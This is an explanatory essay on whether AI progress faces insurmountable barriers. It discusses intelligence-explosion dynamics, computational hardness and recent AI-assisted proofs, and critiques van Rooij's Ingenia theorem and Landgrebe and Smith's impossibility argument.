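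None of these figures isolates the returns to ability. While time horizons were doubling every seven months, the computation used to train the largest language models was growing about fivefold a year. The model in the table gives steady exponential progress when resources grow steadily, even though difficulty rises as *x*². The long trend in time horizons is therefore compatible with steeply diminishing returns.

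The recent acceleration is more informative, because METR is confident that faster growth in training computation did not cause it. But Naam's rule can also produce an acceleration. Suppose resources double every round and the researchers are people whose ability never changes. The level then grows by a factor of √2 each round, so it doubles every two rounds. If AIs take over the research, the level doubles every round, as in the last column of the table. Progress becomes twice as fast and then stays at that speed. A doubling like the one at Anthropic could be the start of an explosion or a one-time increase in speed like this one.

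Cotra (2026) points out in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) within a year. Under the *x*² rule, it would not compound. To learn more, researchers could watch whether progress keeps speeding up while computing power and spending grow no faster than before. But *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* warns that returns measured over a limited period cannot prove what will happen later, because the difficulty may start to rise faster or more slowly.

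*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the next year. *Updates from METR report* (Davidson, 2026) divides the feedback loop into three links: better AI provides more research labour, more labour produces more effective research, and more research produces better AI. Davidson now thinks the first link is much stronger than he had believed. The doubling is also evidence against the economists who expected extra labour to achieve little without faster growth in computing power. But a shortage of computing power for experiments could still slow progress later, and some of the recent gains came because reinforcement learning made progress easier for everyone. Davidson concludes that the evidence favours accelerating progress but is not overwhelming. Even if the acceleration does not continue,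 he expects full automation of AI research to make progress two to three times faster.

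## What makes a problem insurmountable

The AIs in Naam's model stop at level 4 only because he fixes their resources and makes each one start from scratch. Any claim that something cannot be done depends in the same way on four things, which people often leave unstated:

- the goal
- the methods people may use
- the resources they have, such as time, money, data and computing power
- the standard of success, for example whether a method must work every time or only usually

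An eavesdropper who cannot break a code with a powerful computer may still be able to read the message by stealing the key. *Complexity no Bar to AI* lists ways around encryption that came to light when Edward Snowden leaked documents from the US National Security Agency. Without any breakthrough in mathematics, spies can tap cables, plant hardware in computers being shipped to customers, or obtain keys by subpoena.

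### Why something may be out of reach

How long a barrier lasts depends on what causes it, and a barrier that rests on a logical contradiction is permanent. The halting problem is to write a program that can tell, for every program, whether it will ever stop. If such a program H existed, someone could write a program D that runs H on D's own code and does the opposite of what H predicts. If H predicts that D will stop, D runs for ever, and if H predicts that it won't, D stops. H is wrong about D either way, so H cannot exist. But the proof rules out only a method that is right about *every* program. Computational Complexity's *AI and Intro Theory* (2025) mentions a related result, Rice's theorem, by which no general method can work out what an arbitrary program computes, and adds that people did know how most well-designed programs worked.

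A perpetual motion machine fails for a different reason. It would have to do work forever without fuel, which would create energy from nothing, and every careful test so far has found that energy is conserved. An inventor could succeed only if that law had exceptions. Scientists sometimes find that a rule is narrower than they thought. Nineteenth-century chemists had good reason to think that nobody could turn one element into another, because no chemical reaction does. They were right about chemical reactions, but in 1919 Ernest Rutherford reported breaking up nitrogen nuclei with fast particles from a radioactive source, which turned some of the nitrogen into oxygen.

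The amount of computation a problem requires can be as certain as a contradiction. In the Tower of Hanoi puzzle, a player moves *n* discs of different sizes from one peg to another. The player can use one spare peg, but must move one disc at a time and never put a larger disc on a smaller one. All the other discs have to be moved onto the spare peg before the largest can move, and then moved again to go on top of it. Each extra disc therefore doubles the minimum number of moves and adds one, so *n* discs take at least 2<sup>*n*</sup> − 1 moves. At one move a second, 64 discs take 585 billion years. Most claims about how much computation a problem requires are less certain, because nobody has proved the minimum.

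A problem can be insurmountable because the information needed to solve it is missing. A one-time pad hides a message by moving each letter along the alphabet by a random amount, with a key as long as the message. The key QLF moves the letters of YES by 16, 11 and 5 places and turns them into OPX. But the key BPZ turns NAY into OPX, and every other three-letter message has a key that does the same. An eavesdropper who sees only OPX learns only the length of the message, and no amount of computing power will change that. In the 1940s, however, the Soviet Union used some pads twice, and the repetition gave American codebreakers enough information to read some of the messages.

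Other goals are possible but too expensive. In 1980 the chemist Glenn Seaborg and colleagues used a particle accelerator to turn a tiny amount of bismuth into gold, and Seaborg put the cost at more than a quadrillion dollars an ounce.

The remaining cause is ignorance, which people easily mistake for one of the others. The philosopher Auguste Comte wrote in 1835 that nobody would ever learn what the stars are made of. He thought the information was missing because nobody could fetch a sample. About twenty-five years later, Gustav Kirchhoff and Robert Bunsen showed that each element leaves its own pattern of lines in a spectrum, so the information had been in the starlight.

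| Cause of the barrier | What would establish it | What could end it |
|---|---|---|
| Contradiction | A proof | Nothing, unless people change the goal |
| Law of nature | A well-tested law, and a proof that success would break it | Evidence that the law has exceptions |
| Computational cost | A proof that every permitted method needs too many steps | A faster method, if nobody has proved the minimum |
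| Missing information | A proof that the evidence fits several answers equally well | New evidence |
| Expense | A reliable estimate for the cheapest possible method | Cheaper methods or more money |
| Ignorance | Nothing can show that it is permanent | A discovery |

### Deutsch's thesis

The physicist David Deutsch thinks that the laws of nature are the only permanent barrier. In *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011), he considers any physical change that somebody might want to bring about within a given time and with given resources. Either the laws of nature forbid it, he argues, or people can achieve it with the right knowledge. His reasoning goes roughly like this:

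1. Suppose that no law forbids a certain change, but that nobody could ever bring it about, whatever they knew.
2. This permanent failure would be a regularity in nature, and people could test it.
3. Laws of nature explain all such regularities.
4. A law would therefore forbid the change after all, which contradicts the supposition.

Deutsch also holds that a general-purpose computer with enough time and memory can simulate any physical object, including a brain, as accurately as anyone likes. So on his view, people lack only the knowledge to build a mind. He wrote in 2012 that the missing knowledge was a philosophical theory of how people create explanations.

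One objection is that something may never happen even though no law of nature forbids it. The universe probably contains no solid gold sphere a mile across, but only by accident, whereas a uranium sphere that size is ruled out because it would explode. Deutsch can answer that he means changes nobody could bring about, whatever they knew, rather than changes that never occur. But then watching everyone fail is not enough to test the regularity, which weakens the second step.

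A more practical objection is that people may have no way to get the right knowledge. Imagine a safe with a random combination of 100 digits that nobody wrote down. Anyone with the number could open it, so by Deutsch's standard opening it is achievable. Trying every combination at a billion a second would take about 3 × 10<sup>83</sup> years. Deutsch could reply that the laws of nature forbid anyone from finding the number in the time available. But if everything that circumstances prevent counts as forbidden by the laws of nature, the thesis is true almost by definition and no longer helps anyone tell which problems people can solve.

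*Complexity no Bar to AI* raises a similar difficulty about understanding. Some people argue that humans could understand anything an AI can think, because brains and computers can in principle carry out the same computations. The essay's reply is that an ant might come to understand human civilisation if it had galaxies of notebooks and billions of years, but no such ant will ever exist.

Deutsch's thesis is most useful as a challenge to pessimists. Someone who calls a goal permanently out of reach should be able to name the law or proof that rules it out. But the thesis gives no reason to expect success by any particular date.

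### Ways past computational hardness

Michael Garey and David Johnson's 1979 textbook on hard problems has a cartoon of an employee who can't find a fast method and tells the boss that a long line of famous people can't either. Its lesson was to give up once somebody has shown a problem to be NP-hard. Computational Complexity now recommends responding to such a result by trying one of many other approaches, each of which relaxes some part of the original claim.

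People can accept an approximate answer. For example, it is NP-hard to find the best way to divide the members of a social network into two groups so that as many friendships as possible run between the groups. But assigning each person to a group by coin toss separates each pair of friends half the time, so on average it achieves at least half of what the best division does. A fast method from 1995 guarantees about 88 per cent on average. But the *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026) includes a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which implies that guaranteeing a better percentage on every network is also NP-hard.

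The coin tosses also illustrate the use of randomness. A composite number passes a standard random test for primes at most a quarter of the time, so it will pass fifty independent tests less than once in 10<sup>30</sup> attempts. Sometimes randomness is convenient but unnecessary. For decades, the only known method for finding the set of links with the lowest total weight that connects a whole network, in time proportional to the network's size, relied on random choices. In November 2026, Sanjeev Khanna, Aaron Putterman and Junkai Song posted a method that achieves the same speed without them. They credit its main ideas to OpenAI's model GPT-6.2 Astra, according to Aaronson (2026), in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*.

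Another option is to rely on typical cases. Quicksort, a popular sorting method, needs about 25 million comparisons on average to sort a million items, but about 500 billion in the worst case. Programmers use it because the worst case is rare. Computational Complexity's *Does Programming Help You Understand Complexity?* (2026) observes that people today seldom meet a problem their computers can't solve unless they go looking for one. But an attacker can look for the worst case and bring a website to a halt by deliberately sending it.

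A narrower problem may be easier than the general one. Mathematicians have proved that any method that sorts a million items by comparing them needs at least about 18.5 million comparisons in the worst case. But if the items are exam marks from 0 to 100, a program can count how often each mark occurs and write the marks out in order, without comparing any two.

People can also change the problem. A warehouse robot with poor vision can follow lines and barcodes that its owners put on the floor. Someone who only wants the discs of the Tower of Hanoi on another peg can pick up the whole stack.

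Computational Complexity's *Another Step Towards Optiland* (2026) names only one practical exception, which is breaking codes. Code designers want the typical case to be hard, and a key that is 99 per cent right is usually useless.

### Is P versus NP still open?

P versus NP was still open on 28 November 2026, according to Basu and Sabin. Four days earlier, the complexity theorist Scott Aaronson put the probability that P and NP differ at 96 per cent. His estimate had been 97 per cent until October, when AI disproved a related conjecture that most researchers relied on.

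That conjecture, the Exponential Time Hypothesis, concerned 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether *n* variables can each be set to true or false so that every condition in a list is met. A typical condition is "A is true or B is false or C is true". The hypothesis was that, for some constant *c* greater than zero, every method needs at least 2<sup>*cn*</sup> steps in the worst case. OpenAI and Anthropic both posted proofs that it is false. Cook (2026) reports in *An elementary refutation of ETH* that Noam Mazor and Rafael Pass have since written an elementary proof of only 18 pages.

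The practical barrier did not move. Szeider, in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, calculated that OpenAI's algorithm only tries every possibility on any input with fewer than 2<sup>131071</sup> variables and clauses. No computer could store a larger input. Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) adds that the algorithm gives nothing new for the travelling salesman problem. Researchers had also used the exponential time hypothesis (ETH) to show that many other problems are hard. Those problems may still be hard, but researchers now need another proof.

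Some barriers limit which proof techniques can work. Gasarch (2026), in *AI, Math, the document-drop. Non-Tech Thoughts*, describes one that involves oracles, imaginary devices that answer certain questions instantly. With some oracles P would equal NP, and with others it would not, so a proof that would work equally well with any oracle cannot settle whether P equals NP. Maier counts three results of this kind. They rule out families of techniques, but they don't show that the question has no answer or that nobody can find it.

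A result from November 2026 shows how a proof can avoid such a barrier. It concerns two quantities calculated from a square grid of numbers, the determinant and the permanent. For a grid with *a* and *b* in the top row and *c* and *d* in the bottom row, the determinant is *ad* − *bc* and the permanent is *ad* + *bc*. The determinant of a large grid is easy to calculate, but nobody knew a fast method for the permanent. As Computational Complexity's *VP ≠ VNP* (2026) explains, Anthropic's proof shows that calculating the permanent by addition and multiplication takes more operations than any fixed power of the grid's size. This is an algebraic version of the claim that P and NP differ. Aaronson notes that the argument ends by constructing something that disagrees with every candidate, much as D disagrees with H. That should let it avoid the "natural proofs" barrier, which had blocked many earlier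 approaches.

### Barriers in the history of AI

AI researchers have met barriers with several of these causes. *The Mathematics of AI Winters* (Noguer i Alonso and Pacheco Aznar, 2026) examines the barriers behind two "AI winters", periods in the 1970s and around 1990 when funding and confidence fell. It separates three questions that people often confuse: whether a network can represent the right answer, whether training can find it, and whether there are enough data to learn it. The paper does not claim that theorems caused the winters, which also had economic and social causes.

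The best-known example is the perceptron, a network from 1958 with a single layer of adjustable weights. With two inputs, *x*<sub>1</sub> and *x*<sub>2</sub>, it outputs 1 if *w*<sub>1</sub>*x*<sub>1</sub> + *w*<sub>2</sub>*x*<sub>2</sub> + *b* is greater than zero, and 0 otherwise. Training can set *w*<sub>1</sub>, *w*<sub>2</sub> and *b* to any values. Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert's 1969 book *Perceptrons* made it famous that no values produce the function XOR ("exclusive or"), which is 1 when exactly one of the inputs is 1. XOR would require:

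- *b* ≤ 0, so that inputs 0 and 0 give 0
- *w*<sub>2</sub> + *b* > 0, so that inputs 0 and 1 give 1
- *w*<sub>1</sub> + *b* > 0, so that inputs 1 and 0 give 1
- *w*<sub>1</sub> + *w*<sub>2</sub> + *b* ≤ 0, so that inputs 1 and 1 give 0

Adding the conditions with a ">" gives *w*<sub>1</sub> + *w*<sub>2</sub> + 2*b* > 0. Adding the conditions with a "≤" gives *w*<sub>1</sub> + *w*<sub>2</sub> + 2*b* ≤ 0. These cannot both be true, so a perceptron can get at most three of the four cases right.

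A network with a second layer gets all four. Let one hidden unit output 1 if *x*<sub>1</sub> + *x*<sub>2</sub> − 0.5 is greater than zero, which happens when at least one input is 1. Let another output 1 if *x*<sub>1</sub> + *x*<sub>2</sub> − 1.5 is greater than zero, which happens only when both are. The output unit subtracts the "both" unit from the "at least one" unit, takes away 0.5, and outputs 1 if the result is greater than zero:

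| *x*<sub>1</sub> | *x*<sub>2</sub> | "At least one" | "Both" | Total at the output | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | −0.5 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | −0.5 | 0 |

The theorem about perceptrons still holds. Minsky and Papert also wrote that, in their intuitive judgement, research on networks with more layers would be sterile. This guess was wrong, but readers encountered it alongside the proofs.

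In 1973 the mathematician James Lighthill reviewed AI for the British government's research council and blamed its disappointments on "combinatorial explosion". In chess, a typical position allows about 35 moves. Looking ten moves ahead, counting each player's moves separately, means examining about 3 × 10<sup>15</sup> lines of play (35<sup>10</sup>). For an 80-move game, the number is about 10<sup>123</sup>. Lighthill wrote that the best programs played like good club players and that masters beat them easily.

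Programs can avoid most of this work. Once a program has found a reply that refutes a move, it can ignore the other replies to that move. If it examines the best moves first, this cuts the ten-move search from 3 × 10<sup>15</sup> lines to about 100 million. A program can also stop after a certain number of moves and estimate who is ahead. IBM's Deep Blue, which beat the world champion in 1997, used both shortcuts and examined around 200 million positions a second. Lighthill's explosion still prevents anyone from working out perfect play, since chess has roughly 5 × 10<sup>44</sup> legal positions, but beating every human required much less than perfect play.

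Even if a network can represent an answer, training may be unable to find it. Avrim Blum and Ronald Rivest studied a network with two hidden units and one output unit, all of which output only 0 or 1. They proved that it is NP-hard to determine whether any weights make this network fit a given list of examples perfectly. Noguer i Alonso and Pacheco Aznar point out that this result is about the worst case and does not mean that training is hard on the examples people actually have.

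The difficulty also depends on allowing only three units. If the inputs are zeros and ones and the examples do not contradict each other, anyone can fit them perfectly with a larger network:

1. Add a hidden unit for each example whose answer should be 1.
2. Give that unit a weight of 1 for every input that is 1 in the example, and −1 for every input that is 0.
3. Have the unit output 1 only if its total equals the number of ones in the example, which happens only for an exact match.
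4. Have the output unit output 1 if any hidden unit does.

This network only memorises its examples, so it would be useless on new ones. But it shows that a hardness proof for one small network may have little bearing on training in general. The same is true of a more recent theorem, which is claimed to show that learning human-like intelligence from data is intractable.

Vanishing gradients looked like a barrier to training networks with many layers. Units in the networks of the 1980s usually passed their summed inputs through an S-shaped curve called a sigmoid, whose slope is never more than 0.25. Backpropagation multiplies the error signal by one of these slopes at every layer. Over ten layers, the slopes alone shrink the signal to at most 0.25<sup>10</sup>, or about one millionth, of its original size, so the earliest layers hardly learn. Large weights can partly offset this, but they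 also tend to push units onto the flat ends of the curve, where the slope is almost zero.

No one had proved that deep networks were untrainable, and researchers got around the problem by changing the design. Many networks now use units that pass on any positive total unchanged and output zero otherwise. Their slope for positive totals is 1, so multiplying the slopes across ten layers still gives 1. Researchers also chose better starting weights and added shortcuts that carry a layer's input past it, so part of the signal gets through even if the layer blocks the rest.

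The transformer, the design behind today's language models, has a different limit: it passes each token through a fixed number of layers, however long the problem is. Suppose a model reads a long list of swaps among five cups and has to give their final order. Each swap acts on the result of all the swaps before it. William Merrill and Ashish Sabharwal have shown that, under a standard conjecture in complexity theory, a transformer of fixed depth and limited numerical precision can't do this in one pass for lists of every length. The model can get around this limit by taking longer to answer and writing down the order after each swap, so that each step involves only the latest order and one more swap. Merrill and Sabharwal also proved that, with enough written steps, transformers can solve every problem that an ordinary computer can solve in polynomial time, meaning in a number of steps that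 grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size.

### Linear programming in November 2026

Linear programming finds the best plan when the goal and all the constraints are simple sums. For example, it can find the most profitable mix of products for a factory with limited labour and materials. The possible plans form a shape with flat faces and one dimension for each quantity to be chosen. If a best plan exists, there is usually one at a corner. The simplex method starts at one corner and keeps moving along an edge to a better one until no neighbouring corner is better.

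How fast this can be depends partly on how far apart corners are. In the 1950s Warren Hirsch asked whether any two corners of a shape with *d* dimensions and *n* faces are at most *n* − *d* edges apart. A cube has three dimensions and six faces, so the limit is three, and its opposite corners are three edges apart. In 2010 Francisco Santos found a shape that needs 5 per cent more edges than Hirsch's limit, according to Huiberts in *The poly Hirsch conjecture is solved! And strongly poly LP!*. Researchers then turned to the polynomial Hirsch conjecture, which allows far more edges, as long as their number grows no faster than some fixed power of *n* and *d*.

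In 2010, Kalai ran a public collaboration to prove or disprove the polynomial Hirsch conjecture, a weaker version of the Hirsch conjecture (*The Polynomial Hirsch Conjecture Is False and Other Big News*, 2026). OpenAI released a disproof on 24 November 2026. It shows that on some shapes, even the shortest route between two corners has more edges than any polynomial bound. A simplex method that moves only from corner to corner needs at least that many steps to get from one to the other, whichever rule it uses to choose the next edge. No rule can therefore guarantee that the method always finishes in polynomial time. Disser, Loho and colleagues had called the search for such a rule one of the most important unsolved problems in optimisation.

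The proof will not affect how factories use the simplex method. Huiberts reports, citing an AI model, that the smallest shape in the proof has 10 to the power of 10<sup>19</sup> dimensions. Practical simplex programs also shift the constraints very slightly instead of sticking to exact corners, and Huiberts and colleagues had already proved that a simplex method that does this finishes in polynomial time.

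Researchers had also been looking for routes that avoid the edges. Bárász and Vempala, in *A New Approach to Strongly Polynomial Linear Programming*, proposed a method that could be fast even if corners were far apart. Natura (2026), in *Circuit Diameter of Polyhedra is Strongly Polynomial*, proved that short routes always exist if they may also cut across the shape in certain directions. The proof did not yet provide an algorithm for finding these routes.

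Since 1979, people have known how to solve any linear program in polynomial time, but the number of arithmetic steps in those methods could grow with the number of digits in the data. Stating prices to twenty decimal places instead of two might require more steps as well as longer sums. In a strongly polynomial algorithm, the number of steps depends only on the number of quantities and constraints. Mathematicians had hoped for decades that the right simplex rule would provide such an algorithm. OpenAI released one on the same day as the disproof. The disproof guarantees that this algorithm does not work by walking from corner to corner.

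## The claimed proof that human-like intelligence cannot be learned from data

The disproof of the polynomial Hirsch conjecture rules out one family of methods for one kind of problem. Van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024), a group of cognitive scientists and computer scientists, claim to have ruled out far more. In *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*, they argue that learning human-like behaviour from data is NP-hard, so no practical method can do it, including methods nobody has invented yet. They call this result the Ingenia theorem.

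### Dr Ingenia's task

Dr Ingenia is an imaginary engineer who wants to train a human-like AI under ideal conditions. The engineer can use any possible learning method and can keep drawing examples of what people do in different situations, free of errors and sampling bias. Van Rooij and colleagues also grant that human thinking is a form of computation, which guarantees that at least one human-like program exists. Real engineers train on text from the internet and have none of these advantages, so their task should be at least as hard.

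In the formal version, Dr Ingenia gets a size limit *K* and a way of drawing examples from a distribution *D*. The task is to find a program no longer than *K* for an algorithm *A* that, with a probability of at least *δ*(*n*), satisfies

Pr[*A*(*s*) ∈ *B*<sub>*s*</sub>] ≥ |*B*<sub>*s*</sub>|/|*B*| + *ε*(*n*)

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| *s* | A situation, written as a string of *n* zeros and ones |
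| *D* | How often each pair of situation and behaviour turns up in the examples |
| *A*(*s*) | What the algorithm does in situation *s* |
| *B* | All possible behaviours |
| *B*<sub>*s*</sub> | The behaviours that people might show in situation *s* |
| *K* | The longest program Dr Ingenia has room to store |
| *ε*(*n*) | The margin by which the algorithm must beat guessing |
| *δ*(*n*) | The probability with which the training must succeed |

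The left-hand side is the probability that the algorithm does something human-like in a randomly drawn situation. The fraction on the right is the success rate of random guessing. If people might show 64 of 1,024 possible behaviours, for example, a guess is human-like 6.25 per cent of the time. Both *δ* and *ε* can be very small, as long as they shrink no faster than 1 divided by some fixed power of *n*. For situations 1,000 digits long, a margin of 1/*n*² is one in a million. Dr Ingenia therefore needs only a slight chance of producing an algorithm that does slightly better than guesswork.

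### The reduction

The proof relies on another problem, Perfect-vs-Chance, which has no special connection with people. Each example consists of a string of *n* binary digits and a yes-or-no answer. The solver knows in advance that one of two things is true:

- **Perfect:** some fast program of length *k* or less gets every answer right.
- **Chance:** no program of that length, however slow, is right with a probability above 1/2 + 1/2<sup>*n*<sup>1−*c*</sup></sup>, where *c* is a fixed number between 0 and 1.

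With *n* = 1,000 and *c* = 0.5, the extra term is about one in three billion. The solver has to say which of the two cases it has been given. The cases are very different, but data with an undiscovered pattern can look exactly like data with no pattern, and Shuichi Hirahara proved in 2022 that telling them apart is NP-hard.

Van Rooij and colleagues then show that a fast solution to Dr Ingenia's task would also solve Perfect-vs-Chance:

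1. Suppose some fast learning method solves Dr Ingenia's task.
2. Take any case of Perfect-vs-Chance. Treat its strings as situations and its answers as behaviours, and set *K* equal to *k*. There are now two possible behaviours and one is right, so guessing succeeds half the time.
3. Run the learning method on the examples and test the resulting program on fresh ones.
4. Repeat this many times and keep the program that does best.
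5. If that program does noticeably better than half, answer "perfect". Otherwise answer "chance".

In the perfect case, each run has at least a *δ*(*n*) chance of producing a program that beats guessing. If that chance is one in a hundred, the probability that a thousand runs all fail is about 1 in 23,000. In the chance case, no short program beats guessing by a noticeable margin, so the learning method cannot produce one. The procedure therefore gives the right answer almost every time. Since an NP-hard problem presumably has no fast solution, the learning method in step 1 cannot exist.

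The word "presumably" is needed because nobody has proved that NP-hard problems lack fast solutions. Even if none exist, it follows only that the work eventually outgrows every fixed power of *n*. Van Rooij and colleagues make the stronger claim that scaling up to situations of human complexity would take an "astronomical" amount of resources.

### What van Rooij and colleagues conclude

They conclude that nobody will build anything like a human mind in the next few decades, or even a whole human capacity such as language or perception. They call existing systems "decoys". If you find your AI very human-like, they write, "then you are not testing it critically enough". They think building a mind one capacity at a time would not help, because a fast way to make and join the pieces would be a fast way to make the whole.

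They do not claim that minds are beyond computation. They accept that a human-like program is possible in principle, though they quote the philosopher Jerry Fodor's remark that flying pigs are too. They also accept that training may work for trivially simple situations, and they distinguish human-like AI from systems for a fixed task such as chess. They want psychologists to keep using ideas from computer science to state and test theories of the mind, without treating AI companies' products as minds.

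Their prediction that AI will always be wrong in "exponentially many situations" is weaker than it sounds. About 10<sup>301</sup> situations can be described with 1,000 binary digits, so a program that handled 99 per cent of them correctly would still get about 10<sup>299</sup> wrong.

### Why a learner needs a bias

Some learning problems are hopeless. A rule that gives a yes or a no for every string of ten binary digits has to cover 1,024 strings, so there are 2<sup>1,024</sup> possible rules, or about 1.8 × 10<sup>308</sup>. After a learner has seen the right answers for 1,000 of the strings, about 16.8 million rules (2<sup>24</sup>) still fit. For each of the 24 remaining strings, exactly half of these rules give a yes. If all rules were equally likely to begin with, the 1,000 examples don't help the learner predict the other 24 answers.

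The no-free-lunch theorem is a general result of this kind. Lecture notes from the University of British Columbia give a version that covers any learning method and any number of examples. For each combination, there is a distribution on which the method has at least a fixed probability of getting an eighth or more of the answers wrong, even though a perfect rule exists. The bad distribution depends on both the method and the number of examples, so a different method, or the same method with more data, might do well on it.

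Learners succeed in practice because they don't treat all rules as equally likely. This inductive bias lets them draw conclusions about cases they haven't seen. Suppose a learner considers only rules that depend on a single digit, such as "yes if the third digit is 1". There are 20 such rules, two for each position. If the true rule is one of them, ten random examples will identify it more than 98 per cent of the time, and the learner will then be right about all 1,024 strings. But the learner would be useless if the answer depended on whether the number of ones was odd or even.

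Language has the same problem on a larger scale. An n-gram model predicts the next word from how often short sequences of words occur. With a vocabulary of 50,000 words there are about 3 × 10<sup>23</sup> possible sequences of five, so nearly all will be missing from any collection of text. A neural network can do better because it uses the same parameters for many sequences, so what it learns from one affects its predictions for others.

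The Ingenia theorem depends more on a shortage of computation than on a shortage of data. Van Rooij and colleagues mention both time and the number of samples, but the size limit *K* limits how many samples are needed in the yes-or-no cases that their proof uses. Suppose a perfect program of at most 1,000 binary digits exists. About 70,000 examples are then enough to rule out practically every program of that length that is wrong more than 1 per cent of the time, but there are some 10<sup>301</sup> programs to check. An inductive bias can also help with this search by making the learner try the likelier programs first.

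### Guerzhoy's objection

The weak point is step 2 of the reduction, which lets the examples come from any distribution, whereas Dr Ingenia only has to learn from human behaviour. A method might learn human behaviour quickly but fail on the strange distributions of Perfect-vs-Chance without contradicting Hirahara's result. Guerzhoy (2026), in *Taxonomizing Arguments for Language Model Skepticism*, describes the theorem as a proof that some functions are unlearnable, which is different from proving that human-like behaviour is one of them. The full rebuttal appeared as a preprint in 2024 and in the journal Computational Brain & Behavior in 2026.

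The same reasoning would rule out something computers can already do. ImageNet is a collection of more than a million photographs that people have sorted into 1,000 categories. The reasoning applies unchanged if we replace situations with photographs and behaviours with categories. It would imply that no practical method can train a program to categorise photographs noticeably better than one right in a thousand, but neural networks get about nine in ten right. The argument therefore needs a further premise about the data, and van Rooij and colleagues do not supply one for human behaviour.

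Van Rooij and colleagues could reply that sorting fixed-size photographs into fixed categories is a narrow task, like chess, and that NP-hardness is about how the work grows with the size of the input. This is fair, but the situations people deal with are limited in size too, and van Rooij and colleagues apply their conclusion to perception, a large part of which is recognising objects.

Children are a more direct counterexample. A child learns to behave like other people from a modest sample of what they do. If thinking is computation, as the theorem assumes, then so is a child's learning, and Dr Ingenia could use the same method because any method is allowed. Children can learn this way because evolution gave them a suitable inductive bias. An engineer may not know how to reproduce that bias, but the theorem was supposed to show that the task is intractable whatever the engineer knows.

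The formal standard of success is also flawed, because a program can meet it without having learned anything about situations. Suppose a behaviour is a typed reply of a hundred characters. Nearly all such strings are gibberish, so random guessing almost never produces anything a person might write. A program that replies "I'm not sure" to everything will be human-like far more often. In general, a program that always does the same thing will beat chance if that behaviour suits more situations than the average behaviour does. Perfect-vs-Chance is hard partly because "yes" and "no" can be right equally often, but human behaviour is not evenly balanced in this way. The claim that existing AI systems fail even this low standard is therefore wrong.

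### What a repaired proof would need

Guerzhoy identifies two main obstacles to repairing the proof. Someone would first have to define "human-like" precisely. A standard that can be met by answering "I'm not sure" is too low, but one that requires exact agreement with one person would exclude everyone else. A workable definition would have to describe the patterns in human behaviour, which psychologists cannot yet do. Guerzhoy expects that if anyone builds a system with human-level language, they will do so before anyone can formally prove that it is human-level.

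The repaired proof would also have to account for the learning system's inductive bias, because a task that is hopeless for one method may be easy for another, as with the single-digit rules. Proving that a certain network cannot learn a certain kind of behaviour would be a real result, but much narrower than a proof about every method, present or future.

Another approach would be to prove that some part of human behaviour is hard to learn. People can work through logic puzzles with pencil and paper, for example, and some families of puzzles are NP-hard. Guerzhoy objects that somebody would have to define this part, and that it would have to matter enough that a machine without it would not count as human-like. The hardest puzzles would not qualify, because people can't solve them either.

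Van Rooij and Guest still hold the conclusion. Their 2026 article in Current Directions in Psychological Science cites the 2024 paper for the claim that AI systems cannot realistically approximate human cognition in any reliable, general way. In Radboud University's *De sociale psychologie onderzoekt zichzelf, en nu wél goed*, van Rooij warns researchers against relying on AI "as if it's a cheat code". That can be good advice even if the theorem does not apply to people. They could also answer Guerzhoy that nobody has proved human behaviour to be learnable, or shown that today's networks have the right bias for all of it. This is true, and it weakens the argument that human-level AI is inevitable because thinking is computation. But the question would then have to be settled by experiment, which the theorem was meant to make unnecessary.

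Guerzhoy also argues from the fact that nature produced people who can talk. If producing such creatures is intractable, then either P equals NP or something exponentially unlikely happened on Earth, perhaps hidden from us by an observation selection effect. Guerzhoy finds it easier to doubt that P and NP differ than to believe in so much luck. But a third possibility fits the rest of the rebuttal better. A problem can be intractable in general even if the case that arose in nature was manageable, so the existence of people is hardly evidence about P and NP.

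### What the theorem does establish

The theorem holds up as a claim about universal learners. Unless NP-hard problems have fast solutions, no fast method can learn every pattern that a short, fast program could produce. Computer scientists already had good reason to believe this. *How Does Machine Learning Manage Complexity?* (Fortnow, 2026) cites a result by Michael Kearns and Leslie Valiant that a fast universal learner would break modern codes. In public-key encryption, anyone can encrypt a message with a published key, but only the owner of a private key can quickly decrypt it. An eavesdropper could encrypt millions of messages and use them as training examples, with the coded text as the input and the original as the answer. The private key makes a short, fast decryption program possible, so a universal learner would find a program that works.

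The theorem also supports the point Noguer i Alonso and Pacheco Aznar make about small networks, that training may not find a program even if one exists. Developers who want a system to learn something new have to try it, or find a reason why their method suits that kind of data.

Fortnow offers an explanation of how machine learning can work in a world that contains unlearnable patterns. A cryptographic pseudorandom generator turns a short random key into a long string of digits that no fast program can distinguish from coin tosses. The string has a short description that a learner cannot find. Fortnow considers models that, like language models, calculate a probability for each possible next digit and never rule any digit out. Fortnow proves that if such a model predicts these strings at least as well as pure guessing does, it must treat them almost exactly as coin tosses.

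A model that cannot work out what comes next can still assign sensible probabilities to it and learn any learnable patterns around it. If an email contains a password, for example, the model can treat the password as random and still learn the grammar of the sentence. Human behaviour probably includes some patterns that no machine could learn from examples. But people cannot learn those patterns from one another's behaviour either, so a machine could be human-like without them.

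## The claim that complex systems cannot be modelled mathematically

Van Rooij and colleagues accept that a human-like program exists, and argue that no practical method could learn it from data. Landgrebe and Smith argue that nobody can obtain such a program by any method, because it would require a mathematical model that people cannot make. Jobst Landgrebe is a scientist who founded an AI company, and Barry Smith is a philosopher. In their 2022 book, *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World*, they write that engineers will never match even the general intelligence of a crow. Slightly simplified, their argument runs:

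1. An AGI needs an intelligence at least comparable to a person's.
2. The only way to engineer one is to emulate the human brain and nervous system in software.
3. To emulate a system in software, engineers need a mathematical model that predicts what the system will do.
4. Nobody can make such a model of a complex system.
5. The human brain and nervous system form a complex system.
6. AGI is therefore impossible.

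Landgrebe and Smith compare AGI to a perpetual motion machine, and say their argument covers every type of AI software that anyone might invent. They kept the same core argument in the second edition (2025). *Why machines will still not rule the world* (Landgrebe and Smith, October 2026) defends it against theoretical objections and the evidence of AI's progress.

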